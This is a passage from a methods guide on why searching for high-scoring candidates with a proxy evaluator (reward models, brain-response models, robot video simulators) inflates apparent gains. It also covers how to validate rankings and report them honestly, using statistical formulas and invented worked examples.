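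A few large errors are enough to create such a threshold. Suppose, in the earlier example with variances of 1, that one file in 100 has a flaw that adds 10 to its score and makes its real effect zero. If any of the N candidates has the flaw, a flawed file wins, so the winner's average real effect is multiplied by 0.99^N. The average becomes 0.98 for 10 candidates, 1.08 for 20, 0.65 for 100 and 0.01 for 500. Someone who inspected 50 random files would have a 60% chance of missing the flaw.

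Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this general. Let Q(u) be the average true outcome of candidates whose score is at quantile u, so that u = 0.99 means higher than 99% of scores. The average true outcome of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du,

because a candidate at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. An evaluator can be accurate on average and still fail if it is wrong about that 1%.

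The effect of increasing N depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues assume that true outcomes are bounded and that errors are independent of them. If the errors are normally distributed, more candidates always help. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, as in a Student's t distribution, the top-scoring candidate eventually becomes no better than a random pick, because a very high score is then almost certainly due to a very large error. If errors are not independent of outcomes and vary most among bad candidates, the top-scoring candidate can be worse than a random pick.

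Gui and colleagues found few failures when they tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in writing code. With one reward model, correctness was highest with two candidates and fell about 6 percentage points by 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, any selection lowered correctness, by 8 to 17 points at 32 candidates. These results don't cover larger searches or generators tuned to raise the score.

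Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of training data limits the search. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the user allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, searching further brings no more real gain. Data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, although for the smallest proxy ln M without the square root fitted about as well.

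### Images and videos evolved against brain-response models

To find out what a brain region responds to, neuroscientists adjust pictures to increase the response that a model predicts. Like an advertiser, they risk ending up with a picture that has no effect on a real brain, even though the model predicts a strong response.

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used one model to guide the search for images and a separate validation encoder, built on a different image network, to predict the brain's response to the finished pictures. In visual areas, the validation encoder's predictions generally rose along with those of the guiding model, which is useful evidence that the search wasn't merely exploiting quirks of one network. However, both models learned from the same people's responses to largely the same photographs, so they may share errors. Chen and colleagues also used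 the validation encoder to choose which images to keep, so its predictions for those images are no longer an independent estimate of how good they are.

They then scanned six new people, a step most such studies leave out. The target was the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The participants saw 65 images designed to raise its activity, 65 designed to lower it, and three sets of 65 ordinary photographs with high, low or near-zero predicted responses.

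The images designed to raise activity produced a clearly stronger response than the near-zero photographs they started from. Those designed to lower it produced a weaker response on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The generated images were no better at raising activity than ordinary photographs with high predicted responses (p = 0.87). For visual areas, the validation encoder mostly predicted stronger responses to generated images than to the best photographs, but nobody tested that prediction in a scanner.

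In the scans, both kinds of generated image also produced stronger responses than the matching photographs in some mid-level visual areas, perhaps because of their bright colours and textures. This side effect is an example of a shared bias from an editing tool.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments that also measured real responses. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) showed synthetic images to macaques, and Walker and colleagues (2019) showed them to mice. Both groups drove the neurons they had targeted. Gu and colleagues (2023) scanned people and found that images tailored to an individual could produce stronger responses in some of that person's visual regions than images tailored to someone else.

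*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) evolves two-second videos. It builds text prompts from lists of options for features such as subject, lighting and camera movement, generates a video from each prompt, and combines and mutates the prompts whose videos score best. The search can choose only among these options, so it can't make arbitrary changes to pixels. *NEvo* also saves every video at the same quality before scoring it, which removes one source of spurious differences.

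The results look sensible, with faces for the face area and movement for the motion area. But the model that guided the search also predicted the responses used to judge the videos, and no one was scanned while watching them. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may partly reflect the model's biases and call for tests in people.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *BrainJanus* that a common test of synthetic brain scans can be gamed. Researchers often judge a synthetic scan by how well another model can reconstruct the original picture from it. Wu and colleagues took the list of numbers an image network produces for the picture, added zeros until it was as long as a scan, and submitted that instead. The reconstructions scored 100% on four measures of similarity, although the input contained no brain data. Their own model, which they trained without matching it to such image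 features, scored about 73% and 75% on two of these measures, compared with about 95% and 94% for real scans. They used existing recordings and didn't evolve any images.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score fewer candidates | A worse winner if large errors are rare | Errors common enough to appear in a small pool |
| Check the winner with a held-out evaluator | A second model, kept out of the search | Errors that both models share |
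| Subtract a penalty for uncertainty | Several retrained models, and some good but unusual edits | Errors on which the models agree |
| Limit the distance from real inputs | Good edits beyond the limit | Errors within the limit |
| Measure several top candidates | Participants, time and money | Good edits that the evaluator ranked low |

Scoring fewer candidates is the easiest remedy, but the right number is hard to know. Cutting the candidates from 100 to 10 lowers the winner's real effect from 1.8 to 1.1 in the example with normal errors, but raises it from 0.65 to 0.98 in the example with flawed files. Gui and colleagues set their limits using measured outcomes for half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The limits improved correctness by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65 combinations.

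A held-out evaluator is more useful the less its errors correlate with those of the evaluator used for selection. Suppose each evaluator has an error variance of 1 and their errors have correlation ρ. With 100 candidates, the winner's real effect averages about 1.8, and the first evaluator overestimates it by about 1.8, so the second evaluator's score averages about 1.8 + 1.8ρ. If the errors are independent, this is the correct 1.8, but if their correlation is 0.8, it is 3.2, nearly as inflated as the first score. The user could instead select on the average of two independent evaluators, which raises the winner's real effect to about 2.0 but leaves no independent check.

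Training the second model on separate data doesn't guarantee different errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits nearly all the data very well but predicts the greatest benefit at the maximum dose, where the true benefit is zero. A second straight line, fitted to new data, makes the same mistake.

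Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could improve employment on average. The usual model-based evaluation still estimated gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the research teams has since estimated its gains without relying on a model's predictions. Of 55 management papers that used data to improve decisions and reported the benefit, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimised against.

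To penalize uncertainty, replace the score s with s − c·u, where u is the standard deviation across retrained models and c sets how strongly uncertainty lowers the score. In the invented example, edits A and B had the same average contrast across five retrained models, 0.102, but their standard deviations were 0.037 and 0.013. With c = 1, B ranks higher, with a penalized score of 0.089 compared with 0.065 for A.

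Limiting how far the search can move keeps it where the evaluator has data. Gao and colleagues tried a penalty on KL divergence and found that it worked like early stopping, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, such a limit helps only when it stops the search near the peak gold score, and finding that peak requires measured outcomes.

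Measuring several top candidates is usually the best of these remedies when it is feasible, because it alone adds new information about real effects. In the example with normal errors and 100 candidates, taking the top scorer gives a real effect of 1.8. Measuring the top three without error and keeping the best gives about 2.2, and measuring the top five gives about 2.3, close to the 2.5 from measuring all 100. The candidates measured should differ, because near-copies of the same edit probably share its prediction error.

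Real measurements are noisy too, so the winner among five measured edits will again look better than it is, though usually by less. To learn how many more viewers the chosen edit helps, the department should test it again on new viewers.

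## Testing the ranking against measured outcomes

Testing the winning edit on new viewers shows how good that one edit is, but it gives little evidence of whether the evaluator will rank the next set of edits correctly. To find that out, the user has to compare the evaluator's preferences with measured outcomes for many edits.

### A small validation study

In the simplest design, the user makes two edited versions of the same original, scores both with the evaluator, and measures the target outcome for each. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the higher-scoring version had the better outcome, and guessing would give about 50%.

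The user should write down the target outcome and the readout before measuring anything. Otherwise, trying several readouts on the same pairs may well turn up one that looks good by luck, as can happen with trivial baselines.

In the invented example, the health department could define its target outcome as the share of viewers who can state the advice a day later. It could then make two edited versions of each of 40 old videos. It needs many videos because pairs from the same video aren't independent. For example, five edits of one video form ten pairs, but each edit's measurement appears in four of them. A ranking unrelated to the real one would agree with it on at least eight of those ten pairs 12% of the time, compared with 5% for ten pairs from ten different videos.

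The pairs should cover the whole range of score gaps. If every pair has a large gap, agreement with the measured outcomes will probably be high, but that result won't apply to pairs with close scores, such as edits A and B. The easiest way to cover the range is to make more pairs than necessary, score them all, and draw some at random from each range of gaps. Some pairs should also compare an edit with its unedited original, because a bias shared by all edits affects these comparisons but cancels out when two edits are compared.

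Each viewer should see a randomly chosen version, and whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which version the viewer saw or which one the evaluator ranked higher. A viewer can't respond fairly to both versions of a video, but can watch one version of each of ten different videos, which cuts the number of viewers needed to a tenth.

Suppose the higher-scoring version does better in 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%. For an observed share p̂ of n pairs, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

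( p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96,

which gives 60% to 86%. The evaluator is almost certainly better than guessing, but it could still be wrong about two pairs in five.

The result is more useful when split by score gap. The department's placebo edits suggested treating gaps below 0.055 as ties.

| Score gap (invented example) | Pairs that agree | Agreement | 95% interval |
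|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.055 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 0.055 or more | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

These results would support choosing A over C, but not A over B.

The department should also compute how often a trivial baseline, such as choosing the louder version, agrees with the measured outcomes. If the louder version does better in 29 of the 40 pairs, the brain-response model has added almost nothing. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, describes John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6% correct. Critics pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct.

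### Noise in the human measurements

Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't agree with the measurements 100% of the time, because the worse edit sometimes scores higher by chance. Suppose about half of viewers remember the advice, one version helps 4 more viewers in a hundred remember it than the other, and 200 people see each version. The measured difference then has a standard error of √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. The better version scores higher with probability Φ(4/5), or 79%. With 1,000 viewers per version, this rises to 96%.

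Let q be the probability that the measurement picks the better edit and p the probability that the evaluator does. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

observed agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A perfect evaluator has p = 1, so its observed agreement is q, or 79% here. Solving for p gives

p = (observed agreement − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

For the department's 75%, this is (0.75 − 0.21)/0.58, or 93%. The interval of 60% to 86% becomes 67% to 100%. The evaluator might therefore be excellent despite the mediocre 75%, or it might be right only two times in three.

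The user can estimate q, the probability that a measurement orders a pair correctly, by measuring some pairs again with new viewers. Two independent measurements agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 67% when q is 0.79. Correcting the evaluator's agreement for measurement error is only approximate, because real differences vary in size and larger ones are easier both to predict and to measure. It's best to report the uncorrected agreement beside the corrected one.

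Noise also limits tests of robot simulators, where the measurement is a success rate over repeated trials. AutoEval runs real robots and scores their attempts automatically. Viola compared its scores with results from human supervision and found that AutoEval had picked the best of six policies on all five tasks. But each policy had only 50 trials per task. After allowing for chance in all the success rates at once, Viola could guarantee only that AutoEval's picks were within 30 percentage points of the best. Guaranteeing that they were within 5 points would take about a thousand trials per policy on each task.

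### How many pairs a useful answer needs

The number of pairs needed depends on the question. The table shows how many independent pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing an evaluator from random guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

| Expected observed agreement | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

These figures are based on the agreement the user expects to observe, including the effect of measurement noise. If the department's evaluator ranked 75% of pairs correctly and the measurement ranked 79% correctly, the two would agree on 64.5% of pairs on average, and the study would need about 90 pairs rather than 29. Estimating the agreement rate precisely takes more pairs. At a rate of 75%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 72 pairs, and a margin of 5 points requires nearly 300.

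With a fixed number of viewings, it is usually better to measure more pairs with fewer viewers each. The department could use 16,000 viewings to measure 40 pairs with 200 viewers per version, or 8 pairs with 1,000. If the evaluator ranks 85% of pairs correctly, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 12 points with 40 pairs and 15 with 8. The 40 pairs also cover more kinds of edit.

Persson and colleagues treat the size of a human pilot as a trade-off between its cost and the cost of a wrong decision. If a pilot has n participants at a cost of c each, and the chosen version will reach N people, the expected loss is

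L(n) = n·c + N·ℓ·P(n),

where ℓ is the loss per person from a wrong decision and P(n) is the chance of making one after the pilot. For instance, suppose a campaign will reach a million people, a wrong choice wastes one cent per person, and each pilot participant costs a dollar. A pilot of 2,000 people then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by at least 20 percentage points. P(n) isn't known in advance, but the formula makes clear why a novel edit for a large audience deserves a larger pilot than a routine one for a small audience.

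### Rank violation

Pairwise agreement counts every mistake equally, although confusing two nearly equal edits does little harm. Robot researchers often report a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account, the mean maximum rank violation. It came from SIMPLER, a physics simulator for testing robot policies. For n policies with real success rates Rᵢ and predicted success rates R̂ᵢ, it is

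MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(R̂ᵢ < R̂ⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)].

The last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the measure takes the largest gap in real performance among its misordered pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores zero.

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 78% and 40%. If a simulator swaps the top two, the rank violation is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.013. If it swaps the bottom two instead, the rank violation is (0 + 0.38 + 0.38)/3 ≈ 0.253. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases because it ignores the size of the gap between real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives this as its reason for reporting rank violation as well.

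Viola proved that if a simulator compares K policies, ranks one first without a tie, and has a rank violation of v, that policy is at most K·v/2 worse than the best one. With K = 3 and v = 0.013, that is about 2 percentage points. A correlation gives a much weaker guarantee. Viola found 51 correlations reported in eleven papers on robot evaluation, and none was enough to guarantee a choice within 5 points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst-case losses, and a typical simulator with a correlation that high would do far better, but they are a good reason to ask for the rank violation too.

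### The Veo robot study

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* is the fullest example of testing an evaluator on edited inputs, because the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. They used Veo 2, a video generator, further trained on robot recordings. It takes a picture of a scene and a sequence of robot positions, and generates what four cameras would show. The study compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot.

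The researchers first ran eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of ordinary scenes and instructions, drawn from five tasks such as putting grapes in a box. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people watched the generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

The team then used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to alter the overhead picture of a scene, and a version of Veo to generate matching pictures for the other three cameras. Each edit added a coloured cloth as a new background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a pink brush. They recreated these scenes as closely as possible in the laboratory and ran five policies in them.

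For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would lower the success rate the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. Across the four types of edit, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The predicted rates were again too low.

The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only four types of edit. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or higher 7% of the time by chance. A rank violation of 0.06 also means that the simulator put at least one pair of types in the wrong order. By Viola's rule, the real success rates in any such pair differed by at most 12 percentage points. The wrong order may be due to noise in the real trials rather than an error in the simulator. The total of 1,600 allows roughly 50 real trials per policy and type of edit, so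 the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The researchers also compared the five policies under each type of edit. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly for new backgrounds and distractions. The policies were harder to compare on new objects because all five did badly, which left little difference to detect. Judging from the videos, they may have done badly because they reached for familiar objects instead of new ones. For example, the best policy reached for a familiar banana when told to put the brush in the bowl.

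Because the simulated rates were too low, the simulator could be used to choose between policies but not to judge whether one was reliable enough to deploy. The report attributes some of the remaining faults to contact with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

The team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In the simulator, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and another closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Both happened again when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. This confirms that the simulator can find real problems, but it doesn't show how many it misses.

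### Which policies the researchers tested

The correlation between a simulator's predicted success rates and the real ones depends heavily on how much the policies differ in real success rate. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.97. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, it will be about 0.51, even though the simulator is just as accurate. The eight policies in the *PrimeSim* comparison had success rates from 29% to 85% in a physics simulator, so the video model's perfect ranking of them is less impressive than it would be for policies with similar success rates.

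Agreement can also drop when a user considers only some of the policies. Viola examined a test that used SIMPLER to choose among six policies on each of four tasks. The chosen policies were on average 1.7 points worse than the best available. When Viola limited the choice to the two policies per task that SIMPLER confused most, the average loss was 14.2 points.

Another test compared SIMPLER with AutoEval's real trials. Choosing a policy for each task by its SIMPLER score lost an average of 41.5 points compared with choosing the best policy for each task. Using the single policy with the best average for every task would have lost 25.5. However, Viola estimates that using a simulator as a first filter, and testing only its shortlist on hardware, would have saved between 21% and 100% of the real trials in seven of eight robot studies, if the published success rates were exact.

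*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports some of the best agreement so far. It compared six policies over 90 matched real sessions each, with a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002. By Viola's rule, the policy the simulator ranked first had a measured success rate less than one percentage point below the best. The test was easier than the Veo study in one respect, because the simulator received each policy's full sequence of movements. The policy didn't have to react to generated pictures, so errors in them couldn't affect its movements.

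Jeon and colleagues edited scenes without physically rebuilding them. They turned pictures from real trials into eight extreme settings, such as a mine tunnel and the inside of a spacecraft, and ran their eight policies in the simulator from 746 of the edited pictures. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that the simulator could evaluate policies for such places. But the leaderboard comes from trials in ordinary rooms, so the high correlation shows that the edits hardly changed the simulated ranking. The policies might rank very differently in a real mine tunnel.

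A simulator that predicts success rates well may still be wrong about why robots fail. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the video model with the highest correlation for success rates across five policies (0.597) had lower correlations for the rates of failure from bad planning (0.456) and poor execution (0.348). Someone who wants to know what to fix in a policy needs to validate the failure predictions separately.

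*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used simulators from a public competition to check whether a simulator can be judged by how good its videos look, without running real trials. Annotators scored each generated attempt from 0 to 3, mainly on whether its outcome matched that of the real attempt. Across simulators, measures of visual quality had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score, partly because the annotators gave an extra point for realistic video. A measure of background stability had a correlation of −0.45, since a frozen video has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions.

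### The chart-viewing replication

There is much less evidence of this kind for brain-response models. Nasirzadeh Orang and While compared TRIBE v2's predictions with a published experiment in which 20 people looked at charts while in a scanner. Each chart was either a bubble chart, which shows data as separate circles, or a surface chart, which shows them as a three-dimensional landscape. The original researchers reported which type of chart produced more activity in each of several brain regions.

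Nasirzadeh Orang and While obtained the original charts, turned each into a silent three-second video and ran it through the model. They subtracted the predicted response to each bubble chart from the predicted response to its matching surface chart and averaged the differences over 60 pairs, once for colour charts and once for greyscale. The model matched the direction of the human result in 7 of 9 regions for colour and 4 of 5 for greyscale, or 11 of 14 in all.

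Agreement was best in areas that process vision, where 7 of 8 predicted directions matched the scans. Elsewhere, 4 of 6 matched, and those four predicted differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.021, compared with up to 0.142 in the visual areas. One likely reason for the weaker agreement elsewhere is that the people in the scanner were answering multiple-choice questions about the charts, while the model received only the pictures because it has no straightforward way to take in a written question. The missing task is a less convincing explanation for a mismatch in the left superior parietal lobule, an area involved in spatial processing, where the model predicted more activity for surface charts but the scans had shown more for bubble charts.

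Neighbouring regions tend to respond together, and some regions appear in both experiments, so the 14 results aren't independent. If they were independent coin tosses, 11 or more matches would occur by luck about 3% of the time. If they behaved like five independent tosses, a similar success rate, at least 4 of 5, would occur by luck 19% of the time. A crude rule that surface charts produce more activity in visual areas and bubble charts produce more everywhere else would match 10 of the 14 directions, though such a rule is easier to think of after seeing the results. A more basic limitation for someone comparing edits is that all 14 results concern the same two types of chart, so they test very few pairs of inputs, however many brain regions the researchers check.

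Matching the direction of an effect is also much easier than matching its size. A predicted difference of +0.001 would have counted as a match, just as +0.142 would. The predicted and published sizes can't be compared directly, because the published human results are z-scores, which depend on how much people varied, and the model predicts a single average response with no variation between people. An advertiser choosing between two edits that both raise activity needs to know which raises it more, and a test of direction doesn't show whether the model can predict that.

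### Correcting an average with a few measurements

Measured outcomes can also correct the evaluator's estimate of an average effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Persson and colleagues suggest combining it with a human pilot.

Suppose the department, again in an invented example, has 1,000 edits of many videos and wants to know how much an average edit helps. The evaluator predicts an average of 4.0 more viewers in a hundred remembering the advice. The department picks 100 of the edits at random and measures them. Their real effects average 1.5, while the evaluator had predicted 4.2 for the same 100. The evaluator was therefore too high by 2.7 on average, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 edits is

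4.0 + (1.5 − 4.2) = 1.3.

In general, with predictions sᵢ for all N edits and measured effects yⱼ for n of them, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ sᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − sⱼ).

The corrected figure is a little lower than the measured average of 1.5 because the 100 edits had slightly higher predictions than the rest. If the predictions contain any information, those edits were probably slightly better than average.

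The correction is right on average however bad the evaluator is, because the average error in a random sample estimates the average error in the whole collection. A good evaluator makes the estimate more precise. For example, if 100 measured effects have a standard deviation of 3, their plain average has a standard error of 0.3. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. If the errors vary more than the effects, this simple correction is less precise than the plain average.

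The method assumes that the measured edits are a random sample of the edits the conclusion is about. If the department measured only the 100 highest-scoring edits, it would estimate the error for those edits alone, which is probably larger because of the winner's curse. It could sample some types of edit more heavily than others if it knew each edit's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

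Prediction-powered inference doesn't change the ranking, because it subtracts the same 2.7 from every predicted effect. Viola makes the related point that the method estimates averages but doesn't limit how much someone can lose by choosing according to the evaluator.

### New kinds of edit and new model versions

A validation result applies to edits like the ones in the study. If the department's 40 pairs differed in music and pace, it can reasonably expect 75% agreement for another change of music. That figure is a poor guide to agreement for a new narrator or a computer-generated scene, because the evaluator's errors on those may be quite different. Before relying on the ranking for a new kind of edit, the department should measure some pairs of that kind. Twenty pairs would be enough to reveal a complete failure, but the interval for 15 matches out of 20 would still run from 53% to 89%.

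Results are hard to extend even when the new cases resemble the old ones. Viola calculated how many tasks a robot study needs before its results apply to new tasks drawn at random from the same source. For 95% confidence that choices will be within 5 points of the best, a study needs 120 tasks, even if the simulator makes no mistakes on any of them. The robot studies that published full results had at most 17. Automatic translation metrics provide a practical test because researchers compare them with human judgments every year. Viola used each metric's rank violation in one year to set a limit on its losses in the next, and the limit held in only 39 of 55 cases.

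Validating a ranking on one set of edits also doesn't show that it holds for edits found by searching for high scores. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq, 2026) tested a learned simulator on 45 existing policies for each of two simulated walking and running tasks. The simulator ranked about 98% of pairs correctly on one task and 90% on the other. But policies that Ariq optimised inside the simulator did worse in the original environment. Their predicted performance didn't rise on average either, so the search wasn't simply raising the score at the expense of the real outcome. The department should therefore include edits from its actual search process in the validation sample.

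The result also applies to only one version of the evaluator. Persson and colleagues' analysis holds the model, prompt and sampling settings fixed, and changing any of them can change the scores. For a brain-response model, changing the readout or the software that prepares the video can also change the scores.

The department can test a new version of the model without recruiting new viewers. It can keep the 40 pairs and their measured outcomes, score the same files with the new version, and recompute the agreement. Only pairs on which the two versions disagree can change the result. If the new version reverses the ranking in six pairs and is right in two of them, agreement falls from 30 to 28 of 40, which is too small a change to show that the new version is worse. The department shouldn't reuse the pairs indefinitely. Choosing the best of many versions on the same 40 pairs favours versions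 that match the outcomes by chance, and if the department publishes the outcomes, a later model's training data may include them.

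## Reporting the result as a ranking signal

The person who decides which edit to use often didn't score the edits and may see only a short summary. In the invented example, the health department's director might read only that edit A came first. The scores can at most provide a ranking signal, which helps people decide which edits to try first but doesn't show how large their effects are. Even slightly careless wording can turn that signal into a claim about viewers.

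### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| "The model scores A above C" | Both scores, from one named release with the same settings and readout |
| "A is worth testing first" | A score gap larger than placebo edits produce, a score that falls when the editor mutes the advice, and a check that something simple like loudness doesn't explain the ranking |
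| "A probably works better than C" | Measured outcomes for A and C themselves, or for many pairs of similar edits with similar score gaps |
| "A raises recall by 12%" | A randomised comparison of A with the original on new viewers, with a margin of error |

The first claim is about software, so it needs no evidence about people. The second is advice about which order to run tests in. If that advice is wrong, the department wastes a test, so the department can reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for a claim about viewers.

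The department's invented validation study supports the third claim, which is about viewers, when comparing A with C, if both resemble the edits in the study. It doesn't support the claim when comparing A with B because their scores are too close.

A calibration fitted to past experiments could replace the randomised comparison for the fourth claim, but only if surrogacy and comparability hold. The "12%" figure is also ambiguous. If half of viewers remember the original's advice, a 12% increase could mean a rise to 56% or to 62%. If 1,000 people saw each version and recall rose from 50% to 56%, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1.6 to 10.4 percentage points. "About 6 more viewers in a hundred, and probably between 2 and 10" describes that result much better than "12%".

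Simulated viewers do little to narrow such an interval. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted by a language model. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions.

### What to include

| What to state | What its omission could hide |
|---|---|
| Model, exact release and settings | A different release puts B first |
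| Readout formula, and how many others the team tried | The team chose the readout after seeing which edit it favoured |
| How the editor made each edit, and with which tools | The score responds to the software rather than to the content |
| Distance from the training data | The model has never seen anything like the winning edit |
| Results of all the controls, including failures | The score stays the same when the advice is missing |
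| Variation across retrained models | A's lead over B depends on a random seed |
| Number of candidates scored, including discarded drafts | The winner came from 500 versions, and luck inflated its score |
| Grounding data, or the word "none" | Nobody has measured how people respond to edits like these |

If the team skipped a check, it should write "not done" instead of leaving the line out, because a missing line could mean that the check went badly. Readers will understand that some checks aren't feasible. For instance, most users of a released model can't retrain it.

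Writers probably omit the number of attempts more often than anything else on the list, because trying a few settings hardly feels like an experiment. Suppose the department hopes that A will win and tries ten readouts unrelated to memory or to one another. Each has a one-in-five chance of putting A first, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compared 252 ways of setting up simulated participants for a case study with just two psychological scales. Set-ups that matched people well in one respect often matched them badly in another, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by adopting a single best set-up.

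### Two versions of the department's report

Both of these reports are invented, like the department. The first claims far too much.

> **Edit A boosts recall by 12%.** We tested five new cuts of our video with a brain AI trained on more than 700 people. Edit A came first. Its new opening shot activates viewers' memory centres and makes them 12% more likely to remember our advice. Edit B came second with 10%. C and D also beat the original, while E makes people forget. The model predicts brain activity with high accuracy, so we recommend switching to edit A today.

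The second uses the same scores, along with the checks from earlier sections. It assumes that the readout passed the muting test.

> **We recommend testing edits A and B first.** We scored our video and five edits with TRIBE v2, using average predicted activity in one brain region (release, settings and formula attached). A and B are in the top tier, C and D in the second, and E in the third. The scores can't separate edits within a tier, and A scored higher than B in only three of five retrained models. C and D scored no higher than placebo edits. The score fell when we muted the advice. A's opening shot is computer-generated and unlike the model's training videos. We scored no other edits and tried no other readout. Nobody has measured recall for any version. Next, we will show the original, A and B to 4,000 viewers each and ask them a day later to state the advice.

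A sound report puts A and B in the same tier instead of ranking them, because the 0.02 gap between their scores is smaller than the differences between placebo edits. The department can then choose B if it is cheaper to produce or easier to translate, since the scores are no reason to prefer A.

The second report gives no percentages. The "12%" in the first comes from a contrast of +0.12 in the readout's units, which is not a percentage of any measure of recall. Writing that A "may boost recall by up to 12%" wouldn't help, because the number would still have no basis.

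The first report also uses causal verbs to describe effects on viewers: the opening shot "activates viewers' memory centres", A "makes them" remember and E "makes people forget". No viewer took part, so the department has no evidence for any of these claims. The second report describes rises and falls in the scores and mentions viewers only in the plan for the next test. Checking the verbs in a draft is a quick way to find overclaims.

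The phrase "its new opening shot" is a subtler problem because the scores apply to whole files. If edit A also changed the music, the scores can't show which change mattered. Someone reading the first report might copy the opening shot into every other video the department makes.

The first report also makes the common mistake about training data (Meta trained the model on 25 people) and treats the model's accuracy on ordinary films as evidence of its accuracy on edited ones. It then recommends a switch, whereas the second report describes a measurement that could prove the ranking wrong.

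Nasirzadeh Orang and While were similarly restrained in reporting their comparison of charts. They listed what a match in direction doesn't establish, including the exact location of the effects in the brain and what they mean for how people read charts. For scale, they reported that the middle 95% of the model's predictions for an ordinary 52-second video ran from −0.35 to 0.54. Their largest contrast, 0.142, is about a sixth of that range, and their smallest matching one, 0.011, is about 1% of it. The department could add a similar range for its own score. Despite its careful wording, their paper also gives the wrong number of people in the training data.

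### Why simulated rankings are coarser than they look

Since language models tend to exaggerate the sizes of effects, some researchers suggest using only the order of the simulated effects. Hullman and colleagues consider this less risky than treating simulated results as findings, but argue that a numbered list makes the order look more informative than it is.

They argue that most ideas in exploratory work fail, and that many of the effects social scientists study are small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35. Even a slight bias in the model can then matter more than the real differences between ideas. In one set of four simulated experiments, including an auction and bargaining over a mug, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

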